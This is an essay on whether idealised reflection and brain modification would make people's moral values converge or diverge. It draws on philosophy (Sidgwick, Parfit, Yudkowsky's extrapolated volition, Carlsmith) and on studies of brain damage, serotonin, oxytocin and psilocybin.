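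Disagreement counts against hedonism too. Most philosophers who have thought carefully about pleasure don't believe it's the only good, and some doubt that a torturer's pleasure is good at all. If widespread disagreement shows that a method is unreliable, it's hard to exempt the method that leads to hedonism.

The argument supports a shared belief, perhaps only the belief that pleasure is one good thing among others. Someone could accept the whole argument and still love her husband more than a stranger, like the man in Scott Alexander's example. Self-modification would let her bring her motives into line with the belief, but she might not want to, because the change would remove motives that give her a reason to refuse it.

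### Sidgwick's two kinds of reason

Even people who agree that only pleasure is good have to decide whose pleasure to pursue. Henry Sidgwick spent much of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) on this question and was unhappy with his conclusion. According to Gibbard's review of Parfit's *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books, Sidgwick thought that ordinary morality is unconsciously utilitarian, and that our intuitions support utilitarianism once we make them coherent. This argument could account for honesty and promises, but it didn't rule out egoism, the view that each person should pursue their own pleasure.

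It seemed self-evident to Sidgwick that one person's happiness is no more important than another's from what he called the point of view of the universe. But it also seemed undeniable to him that the difference between one person and another is real, and that it's reasonable for Ann to care about her own life in a way she doesn't care about anyone else's. Joan can ask what's so special about Ann's happiness if Ann claims that it is especially good for the universe, but she has nothing to refute if Ann says only that it is her own.

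Sidgwick saw that self-interest and duty would not conflict if God rewarded people for promoting the general happiness, but he didn't think he could prove from ethics alone that God does this. Without such a guarantee, he thought, practical reason contradicts itself whenever the two conflict. What a person did would then depend on which of their "non-rational impulses" were stronger.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to defend reason by applying their test to egoism. They conclude that we shouldn't trust the intuition that Ann may put herself first, because natural selection favoured creatures that looked after themselves. This argument is reasonable, but it may prove too little. Ann's concern for herself seems reasonable because she will feel her own toothache and won't feel Joan's, and that remains true even if evolution explains why she cares so much about herself.

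Parfit took a middle position in *On What Matters*. He thought that when the impartially best act would require a great sacrifice from someone, she often has enough reason either to do it or not to. If Ann must lose an arm to save a stranger's life, she may rationally save the stranger or keep her arm.

Suppose Ann and Joan become fully informed and rational, and both come to accept Parfit's view. They share every belief about reasons, and neither is making a mistake. They can still choose opposite lives, because both are rationally permissible. Their choices would depend on the impulses Sidgwick described, which they could also choose to change through self-modification. Ann might remove her remaining sympathy for strangers because she finds it a nuisance, while Joan might remove her fear of losing an arm.

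## Would one person's reflection lead to a single answer?

One person might be able to reflect carefully in several different ways and arrive at different values each time. Most theories of ideal rationality assume instead that each person has one fully informed self, who wants one definite thing. Two people could know all the same facts, agree about every reason and still choose opposite lives. They would find it even harder to end up agreeing if one person's reflection could lead to several answers.

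Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful reflection has an 80% chance of leading Ruth to one set of values and a 20% chance of leading her to another, and that Owen is her exact copy. If they reflect separately, there is a 64% chance that both reach the first set and a 4% chance that both reach the second. That leaves a 32% chance that they end up with different values, even though neither made a mistake.

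### Fred and the diamond

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to decide what a very powerful AI should do for people who are often wrong about what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. He proposed that the AI work out humanity's volition, meaning what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

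Yudkowsky also takes into account what sort of person someone wishes to be. In his example, Fred plans to kill a man and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky suspects that if self-modification were routine, we would treat Fred's regret after losing his hatred the same way as his regret after learning where the diamond was.

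The two regrets differ because the diamond is in box B whatever Fred does, but what he regrets about the killing depends on which motive he edits. If he deleted his scruple about hatred instead of the hatred itself, he might regret only that he had hesitated. Yudkowsky can reply that Fred wishes to lose the hatred and keep the scruple. That's a good answer for Fred, but it assumes he has a settled wish about who to become.

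Yudkowsky has names for three things that can go wrong when the AI extrapolates someone's volition:

- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. If Fred gets a banana tomorrow he won't want it, and if he doesn't get one he'll complain.
- **Spread** is unpredictability. Perhaps there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana. If he is unsure what kind of person to become, that one uncertainty can affect millions of later decisions.
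- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where many people's volitions strongly agree and few strongly object. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have.

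Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI would leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the whole extrapolation were too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut itself down. (Later in the same essay Yudkowsky partly withdrew his rules for weighing agreement. He worried that people who had to compromise about everything could never agree to stop compromising, and he wanted a strong enough consensus to be able to replace the whole process.)

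Yudkowsky proposes that the AI act on whatever convergence there is, so he doesn't need to assume that people converge. He accepts that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, each the best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind as long as they are all nice places to live. But he also sees a real possibility that 80% of people would turn out to be selfish when extrapolated, and would vote to exclude the other 20%. The result might then not be a nice place to live.

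### Which Ruth is the ideal one?

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, considers the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. He contrasts people with a robot that has "maximize paperclips!" written in a special slot in its program. Engineers could make the robot far better informed and then check the slot to see whether its values had survived. People have no such slot, only a tangle of wants, habits and beliefs that reflection is supposed to turn into definite values. If a person's values are whatever reflection produces, nobody can test a method of reflection by checking whether it preserved them.

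Carlsmith gives an example of three beliefs that can't all be true. Suppose Ruth thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a child far away, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. She could become consistent by giving away most of her money, by deciding that distance matters, or (less attractively) by deciding that she may let the nearby child drown. She can't determine which belief to give up from consistency alone, or from more information about suits or children.

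The answer a person reaches could depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth's view lies somewhere between 0, where only her family and friends matter, and 100, where everybody matters equally. She starts at 50 and reads two books. One moves any reader halfway from where she is to 100, and the other moves any reader halfway to 0. If Ruth starts with the book that moves her toward 100, she goes up to 75 and then down to 37.5. If she starts with the other, she goes down to 25 and then up to 62.5.

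Rereading the books widens the gap between the two possible Ruths from 25 points to 33. If she keeps reading them in the first order, her view after each pair settles at about 33, and in the second order it settles at about 67.

Ruth's starting point hardly matters, though. Someone who began at 0 or 100 and kept reading the books in her order would end up in the same place. So people don't diverge just because one person could reach several end points. They also have to take different paths, as they probably would if they chose their own books.

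Ruth might also wonder whether to read a particular book. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Ruth is an altruist and knows the novel would convince her too. She might call its effect brainwashing before she read it, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes.

With help from Carl Shulman, Carlsmith considers a possible test. Perhaps Ruth should distrust an influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as an orator who could persuade her of anything. But people grow attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few consider that brainwashing. The test would also miss the novel if it works only because of its content.

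Full information could make Ruth's ideal self very hard to recognise. A mind that knew everything relevant would need to be far larger than a human one, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines in complicated patterns. That world isn't conscious, and the being can describe it only as a bit like happiness, or abstract jazz. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which the being considers a terrible mistake. In Yudkowsky's terms, there is a long distance between their values. Carlsmith doesn't think the being's greater knowledge settles whether he should defer to it.

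### Choosing how to choose

Ruth needs a way to decide which of her possible idealised selves to listen to. Carlsmith considers three methods and finds problems with all of them.

Ruth could look for a method that is best whatever she wants. Full information is the obvious candidate, because it would stop her from making mistakes like Fred's. But if she agrees with Hume that facts can't determine what she should want for its own sake, she has no reason to think that knowing all the facts would. Even with full information, she would still have to decide between her love of her family and her concern for strangers.

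Ruth could instead use the method of reflection she already prefers. Perhaps she trusds herself most when she's calm, has slept well and has talked to her sister. But she may be torn between methods, just as she is torn between values. It's also unclear why her preferences about how to reflect should overrule her other preferences. Gary Watson raised much the same difficulty for Frankfurt. People also normally think they can be wrong about how to reflect. If Ruth learned that her favourite method would make her stop loving her children, she could reasonably take that as evidence against the method.

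The third possibility is to use the method she would choose if she were idealised, but she can't know what that is until she has decided how to idealise herself. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is whichever one the best voting system would elect. Requiring only that Ruth endorse a method after using it doesn't help much. If she read the egoist novel and became an egoist, she would probably think reading it had been an excellent way to reflect.

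Each of these choices depends partly on what Ruth already values. If she cares a lot about fairness, she'll probably prefer a method that considers every point of view, and such a method may well favour fairness. This isn't necessarily a fault, since she has to start from some values, but it means that reflection isn't a neutral way to decide between her own values, let alone between hers and Owen's.

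### Trying on other lives

The philosopher Connie Rosati doubted that one person could be fully informed in the required way. In a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviews, she raised two objections to the idea that a person's good is whatever her fully informed self would want for her.

Her first objection is that a person may not care what their ideal adviser wants. Suppose a man keeps pointing out his friends' faults. His adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them. If the man has none, the adviser's wishes may move him no more than the thought of a chocolate-loving self moves someone who hates chocolate.

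Rosati's second objection is that no adviser could properly compare very different lives. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating one doesn't change your tastes. But suppose Ruth must choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity. A normal person has to be sensitive to appreciate the first life fully, and insensitive to appreciate the second. Rosati thinks an adviser who could become either sort of person at will would have no character of her own to base a preference on.

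Actual people face a related difficulty, which L. A. Paul illustrates with the choice to become a vampire. They can't know what a transformed life is like before they choose it. Rosati's objection would apply even to an adviser who had lived both lives. If the adviser lived them one after the other, the second might change how she remembered the first, as with Ruth's two books.

Norlin thinks Rosati proves only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that the objections don't apply to weaker theories, in which the adviser knows only as much as the person herself is capable of knowing. Rosati might accept such a theory.

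That sounds sensible for people as they are now, but self-modification would change what Ruth is capable of knowing. She could understand some lives much better by strengthening her empathy, and might understand others better by removing it. Under the weaker theory, she would then have a different adviser after each edit, and the theory has no rule for choosing which of them she should consult before making the first one.

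### Too many settings

In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the choice of method poses a dilemma for anti-realists who hope that reflection will make people agree. Suppose the right values for each person are those that her idealised self would have. Everybody might agree if there were one objectively correct way to idealise people. But people usually become anti-realists because they are suspicious of objective correctness in ethics, so it's odd for them to believe in an objectively correct way to choose values. Ruth could also ask why she should follow that method instead of the one she likes.

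Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if each person chooses their own method of reflection, there are too many free parameters, or settings that neither logic nor the facts determine. Ruth has to decide whether and how to resolve conflicts between her values, how much to trust her intuitions when they clash with a simple theory, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far from her present views she is willing to go. Even if each of these four settings had only three options, there would be 81 ways for her to reflect.

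The values themselves can also differ in their details. If Ruth and Owen both became classical utilitarians, they would still need to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If they valued several things, they would need to agree on exactly how quickly each one becomes less valuable as they get more of it.

This argument is convincing against perfect agreement, which matters to Moorhouse and MacAskill because they think small moral errors can remove most of a future's value. It is weaker evidence of divergence, because the number of settings doesn't show how much difference they make. Many of the 81 methods might lead to nearly the same conclusions, and two people who disagree about the best kind of pleasure may still be closer in their views than they were when one of them was a Stoic.

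Anti-realists can also partly avoid the first half of the dilemma. They can reject methods that nearly everyone would reject, such as a blow to the head, without claiming that one of the remaining methods is correct.

If moral realism is true, reflection has a definite answer to find, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this makes people more likely to share moral beliefs. But they also think it makes people less likely to act on those beliefs, because a truth that doesn't depend on what anyone wants is more likely to be very different from what people want. They give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of honest reflection you could no longer justify treating your partner's interests as special, but few people would decide against buying the present for that reason.

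There could therefore be exactly one correct answer for Ruth, and she could believe that she would eventually accept it, yet not want to act on it now. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish people who want to do whatever is best from people who want particular things they believe are best. People in the first group would change their plans if they learned they were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people are closer to the second group and would see their ideal selves as rather unpleasant strangers.

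### What happens when people do reflect

There is some evidence about the effects of reflection over short periods, but none over periods as long as a million years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read moral puzzles affected professional philosophers' judgments roughly as much as other people's.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, a larger study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two stories about a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In one, called Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The other was either Push, in which you can stop the boxcar by pushing a hiker in front of it, or Drop, in which you can stop it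 by dropping someone in front of it through a trapdoor. Participants rated how good or bad each act was on a seven-point scale.

| Share who gave both acts the same rating | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read Switch and Push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who read Switch and Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

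People who had just condemned pushing the hiker tended to judge flipping the switch more harshly. The effect looks largest among ethics specialists, but the comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference between them and other philosophers could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they had a stable opinion about such cases were no less affected than the rest.

Wording mattered even more. In one story, a disease will kill 800 people, and you can either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the first such story they read described the options by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when that story described the same options by how many would die.

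Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first boxcar story, but order and wording affected their answers just as much. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later research has confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

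Someone who thought about the boxcar cases for years, rather than ninety-eight seconds, would meet them in many orders, and the order effects might cancel out. The effects would be more likely to last if each judgment became a premise for the next. The 2012 study seemed to show this happening. Philosophers who read Switch before Push were more likely than those who read Push first to endorse the general principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect (62% to 46%). But in the larger study the figures were 59% and 62% respectively, so the effect had disappeared. Order clearly influences what philosophers think about a case, but it's uncertain whether it influences the principles they draw from it.

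Even decades of reading and argument evidently don't produce agreement about ethics on their own. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions. On ethics, the philosophers were divided among theories that judge acts by their results, theories based on duties and theories based on good character, with no majority for any of the three.

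Longer reflection might still lead philosophers to agree. Forty years may be too short, and they get more credit for a new objection than for agreeing with a colleague. The survey also compares people who started out with different views, so it can't show whether any one of them could have reached a different conclusion.

Arguments can change what people do as well as what they say. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a short video, and then had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers used anonymised meal card records to see what the students bought. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports the preliminary results. Among students who had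 studied the ethics of eating meat, meat fell from 52% to 45% of spending and didn't rise again during the two months of records.

That is quite a large effect for one class, and it suggests that argument can move many people in the same direction. But it doesn't show whether the effect would grow in proportion to the number of classes or last a year. Some students may also have bought less meat because of how the video made them feel or what their classmates thought, rather than because the argument convinced them.

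There is some evidence that classmates matter. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, ran a follow-up with 730 students, all of whom read the same argument for vegetarianism. Faunalytics, in a summary with the same title, reports that 39% of students pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for the next 24 hours. In some discussion groups nobody did, and in one 81% did. The teaching assistants thought social pressure was a likely reason. A student who joined the Tuesday group instead of the Thursday one might therefore have made a different decision after reading exactly the same pages. (The groups may also have differed from the start, and a promise about tomorrow's lunch is a long way from a change in someone's values.)

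### Keeping what every version agrees on

Ruth can do something about arbitrary results if she knows they are likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, with different starting points and methods. Ruth could then see how much her conclusions vary. In the two-book example, she would find one simulated self at 33 and another at 67, and realise that the reading order had made the difference.

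She could take the average, which is 50. Averaging works for numbers, but many moral views don't have a midpoint. If half her selves think abortion is murder and half think it is harmless, no sensible view lies between them. She would also have to choose a method again, deciding which selves to include, how many of each, and whether to average them or let them vote.

A more cautious rule is to accept only what every version agrees on. Both of Ruth's selves think that strangers matter to some extent and that her family matters more than the impartial book allows. She could act on that and leave the rest undecided. Yudkowsky proposed roughly the same rule for humanity as a whole. Carlsmith thinks his possible selves may agree on a fair amount. Hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that either would be a mistake for him, even if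 those selves disagree about what to do with a galaxy.

The cautious rule would also help keep Ruth and Owen from diverging, since it stops either of them from acting on an accident of reading order. But Ruth can't use it to decide the questions on which her possible selves disagree. If she has to decide one of them anyway, such as whether to have a third child, she'll need another way to decide.

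### When to stop being open-minded

The researcher Lukas Gloor distinguishes between conservative and open-minded reflection. A conservative reasoner protects some convictions from the start and uses reflection to work out the details. An open-minded reasoner tries to learn as much as possible before committing to anything. Most people fall in between, and Gloor thinks either extreme would be unwise for nearly everyone.

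Open-minded reflection must eventually become more conservative, or it will never produce an answer. If there were a moral truth and Ruth could see it, she would know when to commit. Parfit thought the defenders of rival theories were climbing one mountain from different sides. Gloor, who thinks moral realism is probably false, suspects that if the fog cleared we would see several mountains. In that case, Ruth would have no sign that she had looked long enough. She might spend a thousand years in an ideal library with excellent assistants and still feel that she was making one judgment call after another.

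Gloor still sees value in reflection. Someone who has no idea what to think about creating new people has a lot to gain from open-minded reflection and little to lose. But someone who already cares deeply about preventing suffering could lose that concern through a process whose result might have been different on another day. Gloor concludes that people with firm convictions needn't risk them in the hope that all good methods of reflection reach the same answer.

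Conservative reflection is safer for Ruth and Owen because they already agree on most things, and if both protect those convictions, they can't drift very far apart on them. But it doesn't settle questions on which they disagree or have no view yet, such as how many people there should be. Across a whole population, it would also protect existing differences. For example, a mafioso who reflects conservatively remains a mafioso and becomes more consistent. Self-modification would make this kind of reflection much stricter, because people could edit themselves so that no argument would change their convictions, including mistaken ones.

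Carlsmith ends up closer to existentialism than to the idea that each of us has an ideal self to discover. A friend worried that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. What Ruth would want after a million years is an interesting fact about her, and she may give it a lot of weight, but she still has to decide for herself.

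If Ruth could choose any of several answers without making a mistake, she can take Owen into account when she chooses. Two friends who would each be happy in any of five towns will probably live apart if they choose separately at random, but they can easily agree on one. Ruth and Owen could likewise read the same books in the same order, discuss them as they go, and prefer answers that both could accept. They would have to want to stay close, and to make their plans before either of them removed that desire.

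## What happens to moral values when the brain is altered?

Ruth and Owen can plan to stay close only if they can roughly predict what each edit will do to them. Nobody can yet delete jealousy or halve guilt, but injuries, illnesses and drugs already change people's motives. Researchers have measured some of the effects on moral judgment.

Most of these studies report averages, which can hide divergence. If a drug made half the people who took it much kinder and the other half much crueller, the average might not change. Many studies also give the drug to one group and a placebo to another, so they can't show how any one person changed. The most useful studies for Ruth and Owen are the few that compare people who started out different.

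### Six patients

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps produce social emotions such as compassion and guilt. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six adults who had damage to this region on both sides of the brain with twelve patients who had brain damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. The six had IQs between 84 and 143 and still knew the ordinary rules of morality. But five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had a milder loss.

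Everyone gave yes-or-no answers about 50 imaginary situations. The six patients answered normally when the question wasn't a moral one, or when the harm was fairly remote, as in diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person instead of five. They also answered normally, all saying no, in eight cases of direct harm that almost everybody finds easy, such as abandoning your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

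The difference appeared in thirteen harder cases, such as smothering your baby to save several other people. The patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other patients. (To illustrate, if healthy people said yes 40% of the time, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 76%.)

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that without the usual emotional reaction, the patients relied on explicit rules, such as "save as many people as possible" and "don't harm others". This fits the idea that moral commitments are a balance between motives. When one motive weakened, the patients' judgments changed only where that motive had been outweighing another.

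The injury did not turn the patients into utilitarians like Joan. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers unusually often, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger, whereas Joan would take the money and give it away. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, these patients also tend to judge an act by its outcome and ignore whether the person meant any harm.

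In each of the thirteen hard cases, the share who said yes was higher among the six patients than in either comparison group, so the effect wasn't limited to a few odd stories. But nobody had tested the patients before their injuries, and six people are too few to show whether those who started with different views changed by different amounts. The average result has held up well, and *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several later studies that found the same pattern.

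Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal et al., 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, approved of harming one person to save others less often than healthy people did. The patients also showed more emotional arousal during the task. So if Ruth and Owen began with the same judgments and altered different parts of their brains, their judgments could move in opposite directions.

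### A disease that changes conduct

The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys parts of the frontal lobes. Patients tend to lose empathy, and they are more likely to approve of sacrificing one person to save others, as are people with ventromedial injuries. Their conduct often changes too. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues reported in 2015 that more than a third of patients with this condition at an American clinic had broken the law during their illness, compared with fewer than one in ten of those with Alzheimer's disease.

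The difference between diseases is large, but most of the patients with frontotemporal dementia still had no record of breaking the law. Some may have had damage in slightly different places, or a spouse who watched them closely. Others may have had habits strong enough to persist despite the loss of feeling. We can't tell from the figures which of these explanations are correct.

Dementia is also a poor model of a deliberate edit to the brain, because it weakens self-control along with concern for others. A man with dementia who starts shoplifting may still believe that stealing is wrong. In that case, his motives would have diverged from his family's, but his moral beliefs would not.

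### The price of a stranger's pain

Drugs allow better experiments, because researchers can decide who takes them. Citalopram, an antidepressant, increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), by Molly Crockett and colleagues, compared citalopram with a placebo and with atomoxetine, which acts on a different chemical. According to NEJM Clinician, 24 healthy volunteers each took all three at different times. On citalopram, they were less willing to endorse killing one person to save many when the killing was direct and vivid, whereas ventromedial damage makes people more willing.

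This study did look at how people differed. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that people who scored high on a test of empathy accounted for almost the whole effect, while people who scored low hardly changed. It suggests that the empathetic people may have been more averse to harm from the start. If so, a single drug widened an existing difference, much as editing with k = 2 widened the gap between Ann and Ben. But the study had only 24 people, split into two groups, so the contrast could easily be exaggerated.

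Citalopram also made people less likely to refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Someone who took it to become gentler might therefore also become more willing to accept unfairness, whether or not she wanted that change.

A later experiment used real pain. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 people either citalopram or a placebo. Another 86 received either levodopa, which raises levels of dopamine, or a placebo. Each person made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. Sometimes the shocks would go to the person choosing and sometimes to an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one of these choices and the researchers carried it out.

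Most people are more careful with a stranger's pain than with their own. In the citalopram study, people on placebo wanted about 35p for each shock to themselves and 44p for each shock to the stranger. On citalopram, they wanted 60p and 73p. Levodopa had a weaker effect, but people who took it no longer treated the stranger significantly better than themselves. They also gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment. Neither drug changed how much the shocks hurt.

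Leaving out an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, Crockett and colleagues modelled each choice as

value of the deal = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks.

The number κ measures a person's aversion to causing harm. Someone with a κ of zero would accept any number of shocks to make money. The lowest price a person will accept for one shock is κ/(1 − κ).

This formula shows why it can be hard to say whether two people have diverged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Owen's κ is 0.2 and Ruth's is 0.6, and a drug adds 0.2 to each. Owen's price rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and Ruth's rises from 1.5 to 4. The gap between them stays at 0.4 in κ but grows from 1.25 to 3.33 in price, even though Ruth's price is six times Owen's both before and after the drug.

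Because each person took either a drug or a placebo, the experiment can't show how individuals changed, but it does show one way their values could diverge. Everyone in the citalopram group took the same 30 mg, so the dose per kilogram of body weight varied about twofold, and people who got more per kilogram showed a larger effect. Two people with identical values could therefore take the same pill and end up with different values because one was heavier.

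The effect of altering the brain can also depend on the situation. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, ran a similar task in which people could accept shocks either to gain money or to avoid losing it. In their first study, 80 people spared strangers more than themselves when they could gain money, but not when they could lose it. In the second, a dose of the hormone oxytocin restored the extra concern for strangers when people faced losses, and made no difference when they could gain. If Ruth tested an edit only in comfortable circumstances, she might miss most of its effects.

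### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin has a reputation as a moral drug mainly because of a 2005 experiment in which men who inhaled it entrusted more money to strangers. By 2015, six attempts to replicate the result had failed, according to a review cited by Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022) in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* They add that researchers in this field often play down failed replications and emphasise positive secondary results.

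*Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two more failures, in experiments that measured trust by how openly people left an envelope containing confidential information about themselves. The 2005 experiment's senior author then helped run a much larger test, on 677 men in Germany and Belgium. *Oxytocin and Trust* reports that this test found no general effect, though there was a hint of one among men who didn't trust people much.

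A new experiment supports that hint. 359 men with little trust in others took either oxytocin or a placebo, and those who took oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money to a stranger (University of Zurich, *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, 2026). In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025) combined these data with data collected earlier from 219 similar men and found a rise of 16.9%. The researchers had stated their hypothesis in advance, which makes the result much more credible than most in this field.

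If oxytocin makes distrustful men more trusting and doesn't affect trusting men, it reduces the difference in trust between them. But the new experiment included only distrustful men, so the comparison with more trusting men depends on older data. Among the distrustful men, the effect was about the same however distrustful they were. It's also unclear whether any of their values changed, because a man can change his mind about whether strangers are honest without caring any more or less about them. Ernst Fehr, one of the researchers, suggests that the hormone may make people expect more cooperation or be less afraid of being cheated.

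A study of generosity gives the most direct evidence that people's starting points matter. In *Early life adversity shapes neural and behavioural responses to oxytocin*, Marsh, Jeske and colleagues (2026) gave 54 healthy men oxytocin or a placebo. Each man read short descriptions of strangers, 40 of whom needed help, and could give each stranger up to one euro from a total of 60. The researchers grouped the men by how much childhood neglect or abuse they reported.

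| Childhood adversity | Average donation on placebo | Average donation on oxytocin |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | €20.01 | €9.46 |
| Higher | €8.22 | €15.68 |

Oxytocin seems to have made one group of men much more generous and the other much less, but the overall averages don't show this. Across all the men, donations averaged about €13.50 on placebo and €11.80 on oxytocin, which isn't a statistically significant difference.

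The two groups' average donations were nevertheless closer on oxytocin (€6.22 apart) than on placebo (€11.79 apart). The order also reversed, so the group that gave less on placebo gave more than the other on oxytocin. Within the higher-adversity group, however, individual donations varied more than twice as much on oxytocin as on placebo.

These figures need confirming because the four groups had 10 to 17 men each and the history of oxytocin research gives good reason for caution. In *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026), Nina Marsh says that larger and more diverse studies should repeat the work, particularly with women.

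### After psilocybin

The drugs discussed so far wear off in hours or days, so nobody in these experiments had to live with new values. But people often say that a single dose of a psychedelic drug changed them for months.

In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, 89 healthy volunteers took a placebo or either 10 mg or 25 mg of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Both psilocybin groups reported greater appreciation of life, more concern for others, a stronger search for meaning and more self-acceptance than the placebo group. The differences were still there on day 85.

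After taking psilocybin, the volunteers on average moved in the same direction, towards values that many of them probably approved of already. But the changes in several values seemed to depend on how strongly a person had felt "oceanic boundlessness", a blissful sense of unity with everything. Two people could take the same dose and differ afterwards because only one of them had that experience. The volunteers also described their own values, and people can usually tell whether they have taken psilocybin, so some may have reported the changes they expected.

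Interviews give a better idea of individual differences, though they can't show how common each change is. In *The phenomenology of psilocybin*, some people said the drug had strengthened values they already held, such as living authentically, and others said it had made them question their values. Many described feeling more empathy and less interest in possessions, and one person moved towards veganism.

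Psychedelics can change what people believe exists as well as what they care about. *Navigating groundlessness* cites a survey of users of the psychedelic DMT, in which half of those who had been atheists said they no longer were. The paper also describes a general shift away from the view that everything is physical. If atheists moved towards believers while believers stayed as they were, the two groups would become more alike. However, people whose lives DMT had changed were probably more likely to fill in the survey.

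### Would cleverer people agree more?

Ruth might leave her motives alone and only make herself more intelligent. A person can be intelligent without being concerned for others, so this might not improve moral agreement, as many people hope it would because more intelligent people should make fewer mistakes. Among the patients whom Koenigs and colleagues studied, the one with an IQ of 143 had lost as much empathy as the one with an IQ of 84.

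In a 2025 paper, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates compared cognitive ability with moral attitudes in British adults. People who did better on cognitive tests tended to endorse moral values less strongly. This applied to care and fairness as well as to loyalty, respect for authority and purity. This may be because they are more inclined to question any moral intuition.

If raising everyone's intelligence had the same effect, people's values would change together rather than diverge. But the study compared different people at one time and didn't test what happens when someone's intelligence increases. People who score well on tests also differ from others in schooling, work and friends, which could explain the result. A weaker attachment to every value might even make later divergence easier, because Ruth and Owen would each have less reason to refuse an edit.

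### Do we need better people?

Some philosophers want to use such drugs, or more effective ones, to make people morally better. The best-known case comes from Persson and Savulescu, who restate it in *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement* (2017). They argue that human morality evolved to help small groups cooperate and copes badly with nuclear weapons, climate change and global poverty. We care more about friends than strangers, one identifiable victim than statistics, and next week than next century. Technology also gives more and more people the power to do enormous harm. They conclude that we should at least research biological ways to improve our motives.

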